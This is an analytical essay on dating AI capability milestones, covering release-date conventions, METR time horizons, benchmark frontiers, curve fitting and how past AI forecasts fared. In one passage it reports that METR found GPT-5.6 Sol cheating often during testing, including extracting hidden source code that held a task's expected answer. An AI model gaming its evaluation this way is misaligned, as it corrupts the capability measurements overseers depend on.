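A model's scores can come out before or after the model itself. OpenAI announced scores for its o3 model four months before releasing it, while METR first published a time horizon for GPT-4 two years after the model's release.

Chart makers mostly use a model's release date, because it is public and doesn't change when someone tests the model later. If METR's chart used the date its test results were published, GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both appear in March 2025.

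A chart that uses release dates still needs a rule for determining them. Zhang and colleagues use either the date that Artificial Analysis lists or the first week in which customers used the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, whichever is earlier. They also treat each version of a model as a separate product, because developers often release new versions under an old name.

### GPT-4 and the seven months before its release

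OpenAI announced and released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. If the milestone is 86% on MMLU, GPT-4 crossed it in March 2023 by release date and in August 2022 by training date. The earlier date is before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

Using GPT-4's training date, August 2022, assumes that the model would have scored as well then as the version OpenAI later released. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Willison (2023), describes six months of further work to make GPT-4 more factual and easier to steer. That work may have raised or lowered its test scores. August 2022 is therefore the earliest possible date for a milestone based on GPT-4's scores.

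The better date depends on the question. Someone studying how fast research advances would want to know when the model first existed, while someone studying the effect of AI on schools would want to know when pupils could use it.

### Two models called o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and ARC Prize presented o3's results on the first version of ARC-AGI, a visual-puzzle benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year.

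OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the preview. It could handle images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat, and it had less computing available per question. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but hadn't trained the released model on them directly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives the new scores:

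| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, December 2024 | 1,024 attempts | 87.5% |
| Preview, December 2024 | 6 attempts | 75.7% |
| Released, April 2025 | medium reasoning | 53% |
| Released, April 2025 | low reasoning | 41% |

Going by o3 alone, a 50% threshold was reached in December 2024 if the chart uses announcement dates and in April 2025 if it uses release dates. The o3 preview passed a 75% threshold in December 2024, but the released o3 doesn't reach it at either setting, so a chart using release dates would have to date that milestone by a later model. A chart that plotted the announced score at the release date would show 87.5% in April 2025, although the o3 that OpenAI released that month scored 53%.

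ARC Prize also tried the released o3 at high reasoning, but it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, which ARC Prize regards as an upper bound at best, because the model tended to answer easier puzzles first. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give a score of about 30%. So it's unclear whether the released model could have passed 75% with more time.

### The frontier as a running maximum

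A frontier curve shows the highest score that any tested model has reached so far. Because the curve never falls, it can keep showing the score of a model that the public cannot use. For example, the ARC-AGI frontier in April 2025 was 87.5% if the o3 preview counts, but the best publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested scored 53%.

The curve rises in steps, and a missing test can remove a step. In this invented example, the milestone is a score of 80%:

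| Release | Model | Score | Frontier if all are tested | Frontier if nobody tests C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| April | B | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| July | C | 82% | 82% | 71% |
| November | D | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The crossing date is July if every model is tested, but November if C is not. If the scores are accurate, missing tests can make a crossing date too late but never too early. A chart maker who has scores only for A, B and D can conclude that the first model above 80% came out after April and no later than November. The April limit holds only if no untested model released by then would have scored above 80%.

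In OpenAI's comparison on GPQA, GPT-4o scored below an expert line at 65% and o1-preview scored above it, so the crossing lies between May and September 2024. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, but the comparison didn't include it. A chart based on that comparison alone couldn't show whether Claude crossed the line before o1-preview.

### Gaps in METR's record

METR warns readers not to treat its time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. It has limited capacity and prioritizes models whose results will inform risk assessments. A full measurement typically takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes it only if the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate.

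The delay between a model's release and its appearance in METR's log varies widely:

| Model | Release | Added to METR's log |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 19 December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | not by 6 October 2026 |

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on 6 October 2026 the latest entry in the log was still from 8 May. The chart had so gained no models for nearly five months, although Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

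When METR adds a model late, it still plots the model at its release date. This can make the crossing date months earlier, so two people who read the chart at different times may date the same milestone differently. The most recent part of the curve is the most likely to change.

Testing a model doesn't always give a reliable time horizon. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) ran it on the usual task suite and found that its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

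METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR couldn't use those tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's ability, but it judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. Such a result may show that a model has passed a given threshold, but not by how much.

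Some gaps in the test results for old models will probably never be filled, because outsiders cannot test a model version after its developer stops serving it, unless the developer has published the model itself. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a version after a median of sixteen months.

### Old models in new studies

People also date milestones from academic studies, many of which test models that are already out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how far behind these models were. Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. A language model then picked out 18,574 papers that tested named language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming.

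For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the tested model with the highest ECI. They subtracted its ECI from the ECI of the best model publicly available when the paper's researchers ran their test. They could do this for 12,668 papers.

The test date was often the missing piece. Of the papers whose full text they could read, only 18.4% gave one. For the others, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, unless the model came out later than that. The median gap depends strongly on this assumption:

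| Test date, if the paper gives none | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that state the date | 3.52 |

The frontier rose by about 12.5 ECI points a year over this period, so the main estimate of 10.45 points equals about ten months of progress, and 3.52 points equals three to four months. The last row is based on only 746 papers, whose authors may also have chosen a model more carefully. The gap was positive under every assumption, and in the main analysis it grew by about four points a year. In early 2026, the best model in a paper was still most often GPT-4o, from May 2024.

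Gringras and Salahshoor also compared tested models with stronger ones from the same family, released no more than 90 days apart. Most of these comparisons paired GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, whose dates in the data were exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 makes the difference 91 days, which excludes the pair and lowers the median gap from 12.63 points to 8.54.

An estimated 52.5% of the papers' abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general, rather than about the model tested. Suppose a paper from April 2026 concludes that AI can't interpret a certain kind of medical scan. If the model it tested was 14.84 points behind the frontier at publication, the finding describes what the best models could do about fourteen months earlier, so it isn't good evidence that no AI system could do the task in 2026.

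A success is easier to date. If GPT-4 passes a test in a 2026 paper, AI was already able to pass it by March 2023, provided the researchers used the original version of GPT-4 and no aids that came later. Dating the milestone by the paper's year would place it three years too late.

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they don't know how many negative findings would change. They found no clear difference in the gap when comparing papers with negative and positive conclusions, so there is no sign that the negative findings come mainly from the studies with the most outdated models.

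### Demonstrated, public, downloadable and affordable

"AI can do this" may mean that one company has shown it once, that anyone can buy access to a model that does it, that anyone can download such a model, or that such a model costs no more than a stated amount. These milestones can be years apart.

ARC Prize's Grand Prize combines several of them. It requires a score of 85% from an open-source system that uses little computing. The o3 preview scored 87.5% in December 2024, but it was not open-source and was expensive to run. OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from the later price of another model, o3-pro. The estimate was about $4,560 per puzzle with 1,024 attempts and about $27 with six. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

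One can roughly estimate when the price of such a result will match the human price. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of AI of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, mostly because new models offer better value rather than because developers cut the prices of old ones. The time for a price to fall from P₀ to P₁ is then

years = ln(P₀ / P₁) / ln(1 / 0.3)

At that rate, a cost of $27 would drop to $5 in 1.4 years, in about May 2026, and a cost of $4,560 would drop to $5 in 5.7 years, in 2030. At the slower decline of 40% a year that Zhu estimated, the drop from $27 to $5 would take 3.3 years, until 2028. Both rates are market-wide averages, and a particular task can also become cheaper because a newer model needs fewer tokens to do it.

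Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that people can run the models on their own computers. Their lag is the time between the first public model to cross a capability threshold and the first open-weight model to cross it. The lag looks too short if nobody tested the first closed model to cross, and too long if nobody tested the first open-weight one.

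Open-weight models also take extra work to test. METR has to find a company that runs the model correctly and, because the tasks are private, keeps no data. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, came out on 24 April 2026, the day GPT-5.5 became available to software developers. Neither had an entry in METR's log by early October, so the log couldn't show how far apart they were.

### Models that only their developers can use

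Developers have models before they release them, so a chart of public models gives late dates for milestones about what AI can do anywhere. Even METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers only public models.

The length of this delay is generally unknown. For GPT-4 it was about seven months from the end of training, which outsiders know only because OpenAI later disclosed it. Subtracting seven months from every date wouldn't correct a chart, since companies may hold some models back for longer and release others almost at once. Some models, such as the o3 preview, are never released. If OpenAI hadn't announced the o3 preview's results, its 87.5% score would be missing from public charts.

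## From a level to a year

Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI's best MMLU score rose from 43.9% to 86.4%, or about 14 points a year. Between 2024 and 2025 it rose by 1.5 points. A one-point error in a score therefore shifts the estimated date of reaching a given level by less than a month in the first period and about eight months in the second.

The same arithmetic works for any chart. If the frontier rises steadily, its level at time t is L₀ + rt, where L₀ is the starting level and r is the rate of progress. It reaches a milestone at level M when t = (M − L₀) / r. If the chart puts every level too high by e, the crossing date comes out too early by e / r:

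error in date = error in level ÷ rate of progress

An error in the human line has the opposite effect. If the line is too high by e, the date is too late by e / r.

Time horizons grow by doubling, so their steady rate is a number of doublings per year. If the horizon doubles every T months, a horizon that is wrong by a factor of k is wrong by log₂(k) doublings, and

error in date = T × log₂(k) months

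Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months in March 2025, and Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months in November 2026. The next table converts the main errors in METR's horizons into time at both rates. The factor of 2.3, for people who are systematically faster or slower than typical professionals, comes from ErnestScribbler. The last factor is the ratio between the ends of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The other factors come from METR (2026).

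| Source of error | Factor | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of success curve | up to 1.5 | 2 months | 4 months |
| Mix of tasks | often 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Unusually fast or slow people | 2.3 | 4 months | 8 months |
| Noise in the human times | up to 2.5 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Whole interval for Opus 4.6 | 12.5 | 13 months | 25 months |

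Fast progress makes past crossings easier to date, because the best models spend less time near the threshold. Even if METR's horizons were wrong by a factor of ten, a possibility Kwa and colleagues considered, the dates would move by 12 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. But gaps between releases limit how precisely a crossing can be dated. If no new model came out for five months, measuring the level more accurately can't narrow the date much further.

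The rule also works for the ECI. On the original scale, Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year and that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. Dividing 0.2 by 0.55 gives 0.36 years, so the ten models spanned about four months of progress.

The rate of progress used to date a milestone has to be the rate near the point where the trend crosses it, and it should be on the same scale as the level. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI models. In that range, a small error in a model's estimated ability therefore changes its estimated horizon a lot, but a steadily improving series of models also passes through the range quickly. These two effects largely cancel, so the date of a ten-minute horizon is less uncertain than the errors in the horizons suggest.

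### Errors that all models share

The 13-month interval for Opus 4.6 overstates the uncertainty about when the frontier reached eight hours, because results for neighbouring models can rule out some of the dates it allows. If Opus 4.6 really had a horizon of 66 hours in February 2026, then at 3.6 months per doubling, the frontier passed eight hours about 11 months earlier, in March 2025. But METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, at one hour, with an upper limit of 106 minutes.

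How much additional models help depends on whether their errors are independent. If nine models near the crossing are each typically off by one doubling, in unrelated directions, a line through them is off by about a third of a doubling, or just over a month at the faster rate. If the test suite makes all nine look twice as good as they are, the line is off by a whole doubling, and adding more models won't reduce that error.

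The errors in METR's estimates are largely shared across models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude was obviously better. A METR researcher replied that the intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about the task suite, so differences between models are generally significant. METR had earlier said, more cautiously, that the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller". Readers can therefore be more confident that one model overtook another than that either had passed a four-hour time horizon.

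Some errors affect strong models more than weak ones, which changes the slope of the trend as well as its height. METR's adjustment for noise in the human times made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. A line from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 4.6 months without the adjustment and 5.0 months with it.

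### Why forecasts widen

If the frontier has already passed a capability level, there are measured models both below and above it, but a forecast has only models below it to work from. The forecast's error therefore depends on the rate of progress and on how far the frontier still has to go.

Ho and colleagues' 95% interval for the frontier's rate runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units a year. At those rates, a rise of 0.2 units would take 3.6 to 5.3 months, a range of less than two months. They extended their trend three years, to October 2028, which implied a rise of 1.65 units. At the same two rates, that rise would take 2.5 to 3.7 years, a range of 14 months. These calculations assume that the starting level is exactly right and that the line stays straight.

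For a milestone n doublings away, each month of error in the doubling time adds n months to the error in the date. Two forecasters who agree closely about last year's capabilities can therefore differ by years on when a milestone in the next decade will be reached.

### Fitting a doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line by least squares. The slope of the line gives the doubling time. The result depends on the tasks and on which models go into the fit, as METR showed when it changed its suite in January 2026:

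| Models included | First suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes the change since 2023 as 20% faster progress, but 20% is the drop in the doubling time. The number of doublings per year rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8.

The estimate since 2019 barely moved, partly because METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new suite. In a least-squares fit, points far from the middle of the period have the most influence on the slope, and GPT-2 is at one end. The estimate's stability is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if METR had retested every model.

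The new estimate for the period since 2023 lies inside the old one's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. METR notes that this interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and that the two suites share many tasks, so a change of 34 days is large for a partial revision.

The starting year affects the doubling time even more than the suite does. On the January suite, it is 196 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. A short window follows recent changes more closely but depends on fewer models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far. Five months later, METR's doubling time for models since 2024 on the original suite was 109 days, a figure that included models released after August, such as Opus 4.5.

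These choices matter much more for distant milestones than for near ones. The next table shows how long the frontier would take to reach longer horizons at each of the three rates on the newer suite, starting in November 2025 from the January estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 131 days | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0.6 | 2 months | 3 months | 4 months |
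| 40 hours | 2.9 | 8 months | 12 months | 19 months |
| 160 hours | 4.9 | 14 months | 21 months | 32 months |

At all three rates, the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2026. It would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, between early 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the rate.

The fit doesn't explain why the trend should continue. *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, would by then take up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so fast. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

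### Looking for a speed-up

If progress sped up in 2024, a single straight line fitted to the years before and after will date future milestones too late. Ho and colleagues looked for such a change by fitting two joined straight lines to the frontier models on their scale. They used a computer to choose the date where the lines met, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was at least twice as steep as the first.

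The two lines fit best when they met in April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before then and 0.689 units a year afterward. This 1.95-fold speed-up fell just short of the paper's threshold. Forecasts depend on which rate is used. From GPT-5's capability of 2.65, reaching 4 would take 3.8 years at the earlier rate, 2.5 years at the average rate of 0.55, and 2.0 years at the later rate.

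Ho and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data. When the simulated rate of progress doubled and the noise was moderate, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when progress was steady, it still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a real acceleration has occurred, and that the method would always detect one. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises that probability to 1 / (1 + 0.38), or 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

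In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, using only the earlier models, then checked how well each curve predicted models released over the following six months. It repeated this test as it added models to the fit. It also ran versions of the test that filled in the days between releases, because a company that releases models more often can otherwise seem to be making faster progress.

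On the ECI, METR's horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictions came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to reveal much of a change.

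Progress may have accelerated again since then. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

### Four curves through the same points

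Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's results on the January suite. One has ability rising in a straight line, which means that the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve makes ability accelerate, a power law lets it speed up or slow down, and an S-curve makes it level off. All four fitted about equally well, including when Moss scored their predictions on left-out data. Their forecasts for a 50% chance of success differ widely:

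| Curve | One-month horizon | 95% range | 125-year horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | March 2028–May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031–October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027–January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028–January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027–October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028–March 2032 |
| S-curve | almost never | – | almost never | – |

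Without the S-curve, the average dates for a one-month horizon are ten months apart. For a horizon of 125 years of work, a threshold Moss took from forecasts of automated programming, they are 31 months apart. Each range covers only the uncertainty within one curve, so a reader who picks a single row will be too confident.

A METR researcher replied that the results go back to 2019, and that most of the curved shapes would probably fit those early years badly. Moss then added the older models and found that the four curves still fitted about equally well. But the early results put a bend in the record that no single smooth curve follows closely. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The data barely moved the estimate of that date from where Moss's starting assumptions had put it.

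*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) also fitted an S-curve to METR's original data and concluded that a plateau was plausible. An S-curve is hard to rule out because its early part looks exponential. If the horizon itself follows an S-curve, it is only 10% below its initial exponential curve when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. At half the ceiling it is a factor of two below, which is about the usual size of METR's error bars. A good exponential fit is therefore only weak evidence against a ceiling well above the present level. But no plateau had appeared by November 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours.

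The same problem arises at the other extreme. A simple equation for growth that feeds on itself is

dA/dt = kAʳ

where A is the level of AI and k is a constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and if r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. In more realistic models, growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that one can't tell which will happen from the returns over a limited period.

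METR's study of its own modelling choices examined the curve fitted to each model, not the trend over time. METR tried eleven other ways of relating Opus 4.6's success rate to task length. Some set a minimum failure rate for easy tasks, since even a trivial task can go wrong, and others averaged the results on tasks of similar length. The estimates of the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, or two months at the current pace. The version that best predicted results on unseen task families gave every model the same slope. The choice between Moss's curves matters about five times as much as the choice among these methods for the one-month milestone.

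Moss's dates for 80% success provide a test of the conversion rule. An 80% success milestone can refer to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The second is harder to reach, because difficult tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. Moss put the two horizons roughly a factor of ten apart. For a one-month horizon, the stricter definition delays the date by 20 months on the straight line but by only 11 on the quadratic curve, which is rising faster by then.

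Moss first thought METR reported the easier kind of 80% horizon, but withdrew that claim after METR's researchers replied that their method is closer to the stricter kind. One of them had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones, while Moss's strict version gave much shorter ones. Part of the difference may come from tasks without a human timing, which Moss treated like the others.

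### Does capability have equal units?

Each of these fits assumes that distances on the vertical axis are meaningful. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that they aren't. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, slowing down or making a big leap all require an interval scale, which has equal units throughout, and Lewis thinks no such scale exists for AI capability.

A narrow claim can avoid this requirement. For example, "The horizon on METR's tasks doubles every 3.6 months" is about hours of human work, and an hour is always the same length. Lewis accepts that time has real units and a real zero. The difficulty arises when people use the chart to measure general AI capability.

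That use depends on two links, from the test result to the skill the test measures, and from that skill to the ability people care about. Rough links are enough for a ranking. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better. The size of a gap between scores carries over to the ability only if both links are almost exact. A 100-metre time measures running speed almost exactly, and speed helps a footballer, but a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football.

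Lewis then argues that the available scales don't have links that tight. The ECI's distances depend on its S-shaped curve, and the data don't favor that curve over all others. The fit also assumes that the curve has the same shape for every benchmark and can only be shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, Lewis says, the scores would determine little more than the order of the models. Lewis agrees that reasonable curves give similar charts, but similar charts can still measure speed badly. Replacing each ECI value with the model's rank discards all the distances, yet the ranks have a correlation of about 0.97 with the original values. Ranks would be a terrible measure of speed, since a company could create an apparent burst of progress by releasing one improvement as a hundred small ones.

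Lewis uses time horizons to argue that the unit of capability is a choice. Opus 4.5 had a corrected horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If equal numbers of minutes were equal amounts of capability, the step between them would be a larger advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5. Almost nobody believes that, and METR's usual chart avoids implying it by giving equal space to each doubling. People's working times rise roughly exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so an exponential rise in the horizon may correspond to steady progress in ability. On METR's suite, each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved corresponds to about one doubling, so the same results can look nearly straight when plotted as the share of tasks solved and sharply curved when plotted in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch suggests that even doublings aren't equal steps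 in difficulty.

Lewis's most testable claim is that the 2024 acceleration could be an artefact. Around then, developers introduced reasoning models and researchers introduced many new tests of mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes on the ECI about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so they separate similar models more sharply. METR's suite changes similarly, from single-step tasks at the bottom to longer ones above. A small gain on each step becomes a large gain on a task of many steps, as with long answers scored all-or-nothing. Steady improvement could therefore look like a speed-up once models moved on to the longer tasks, and the ECI and METR's chart would both show it because they share the same flaw.

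Lewis calls this far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be sharper, in which case the ECI's slopes already correct for that. WeirdML, the measure that shows no acceleration, fits Lewis's account because its tests didn't change, but it also fits Epoch AI's, in which training on programming and mathematics sped up progress on those skills more than on others. Continued fast growth since 2024 doesn't distinguish between the two accounts either, because both predict a line that stays steeper after the bend.

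Lewis also resists the view that "true capability" is an empty phrase and that only the measures exist. People can sensibly say that how happy a childhood is isn't proportional to the money spent on birthday presents, even if they can't define a happy childhood exactly. They can also compare some gaps without a unit, for instance by judging that the United States is much further from North Korea in democracy than it is from Iceland. So a reader may reasonably hold that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-5 was bigger than the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, without being able to say how many times bigger.

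The problem might be temporary. Early thermometers also gave different readings, because mercury and alcohol expand differently, and scientists had to go back and forth between theory and measurement for a long time to develop a proper temperature scale. Lewis considers AI a harder case, because its measures differ on the whole shape of progress and there are few fixed points, like freezing and boiling, to check them against. In the meantime, he considers economic indicators the least bad summary, since they at least measure something people care about directly.

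### What an ordering is enough for

METR's January results for three models show which conclusions depend on the units. The models were released at almost equal intervals of a little under four months.

| Model | Release | Horizon | Gain in minutes | Gain in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 93 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 106 | 0.58 |

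Progress in the second gap sped up slightly when measured in minutes but slowed by about 30% when measured in doublings. In either unit, Opus 4.5 is the first of the three models above a four-hour line, as it would be on any other scale that kept the models and the line in the same order. Lewis's argument therefore doesn't undermine a crossing date, as long as the milestone is defined by the test. For a broader milestone, such as doing a programmer's job, the test would also have to put models in the right order relative to that job.

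Changing the scale also has little effect on the size of a small dating error. Suppose the frontier is at four hours, doubling every 131 days, and the measured horizon is 12 minutes too long. In minutes, the frontier is rising by 1.27 a day, so the date is wrong by about nine days. In doublings, the error is 0.07, and 0.07 × 131 is again about nine days. The change of scale multiplies the error and the rate by nearly the same factor, so their ratio, which is the dating error, hardly changes. When the measurement error is large, the factors are different, and the two scales can give different dating errors.

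A forecast depends on which scale is extended, because a straight line on one scale can be a curve on another. If each 6 points on METR's suite is worth one doubling of the time horizon, a model that solves 76% of the tasks has room for only four more doublings before it reaches 100%. A forecast of the score has to stop there, but a forecast of the horizon can continue to months or years of work, beyond any task in the suite. A model's horizon can even become infinite while it is still unreliable. If it solved 60% of tasks at every length, its success rate would never drop to 50%, so it would have no finite 50% horizon despite failing 40% of tasks. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that time horizons are probably the wrong measure for studying explosive growth, because they can go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing the same.

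## How past forecasts of milestones turned out

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers in mid-2016 when AI would reach 32 milestones. Each milestone went to a random subset of the respondents. They gave either the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, or the chance that it would be feasible by each of three given years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The forecast for each milestone is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

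| Milestone | Standard in the question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2022 |
| Translate | about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 |
| Write a school essay | high grades in a high-school history class | 2026 |
| Putnam mathematics contest | as well as the best human entrants | 2050 |
| Mathematical research | routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose the theorems | 2059 |

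### Translation by 2024, essays by 2026

The summary of the 2016 survey reports a forecast that AI will outperform humans at translation by 2024, and the caption of its timeline chart refers to expert or professional performance. But the 42 researchers who answered the translation question were asked about a lower standard, AI about as good as a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", for most types of text and most popular languages.

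The date depends on which version of the milestone is used. Microsoft announced in March 2018 that its system had matched human translators on Chinese-to-English news, but that is only one language pair and one type of text. General chatbots cover far more of both, so March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, is a reasonable guess for the standard in the question, about a year earlier than the forecast. Professional quality across most types of text would come later, and the survey doesn't specify a test that could determine when.

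The essay has to "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got a 5, the top grade, on AP US History, an American high-school exam that includes essays. That puts the milestone in March 2023 at the latest, nearly three years early. GPT-4 got only a 2 on the AP exams in English language and English literature, so a question about literature essays would have a later date.

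The meaning of the plagiarism condition has also changed. In 2016, plagiarism software looked for passages copied from other texts, and a model that writes new sentences passes that check easily. Some schools now also use software that tries to recognise AI writing. If an essay has to pass that check too, the date of the milestone depends on which detector the school uses, and AI that had already met the condition could fail it once the detector improved.

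The surveys also differ in what it means to reach a milestone. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put most of the same questions to a larger group in 2023. They called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) instead asked when milestones would be achieved and made public. If GPT-4 was the first model that could write the essay, the rules give these dates:

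| Rule | Date of the essay milestone |
|---|---|
| A leading lab could build the model within a year | about August 2021 |
| The model exists | August 2022 |
| The public can use the model | March 2023 |

The first date assumes that OpenAI could have built GPT-4 in a year. All three dates are based on the same model and exam result, yet they span 19 months.

### Laundry and mathematics

The 2016 forecast of when AI would be able to fold laundry was too early. In the 2023 survey, nearly two years after the forecast date, researchers still expected the task to become feasible within the next ten years. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Grace and colleagues kept every old milestone in the questionnaire, including any that AI might already have reached.

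AI has progressed faster in mathematics than forecast. The forecast date for research-level mathematics was 2059 in the 2016 survey and about 2045 in the 2023 survey. By August 2026, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a Planned Obsolescence post by METR's Ajeya Cotra. In January, Cotra had given AI only about a 20% chance of writing a paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference by the end of the year. In August, Cotra thought AI had already achieved this in spirit, but several people objected that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. The 2016 survey's definition of the milestone doesn't mention writing, but it does require AI to choose its own theorems and prove them routinely.

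The wording of a question can change both the forecast and the date on which it comes true. In 2023, researchers who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The combined forecast was 2047, compared with 2116 for the similar-sounding milestone of automating every occupation. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording produces better forecasts.

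### Steinhardt's contest

Benchmark forecasts are easier to score, because the question names a test and a day. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters had to predict the best score on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years, and accurate forecasts earned money. MATH, the best known of the four, consists of mathematics contest problems with free-form answers. The best score at the time was 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, gives the first results:

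| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 with misleading images | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

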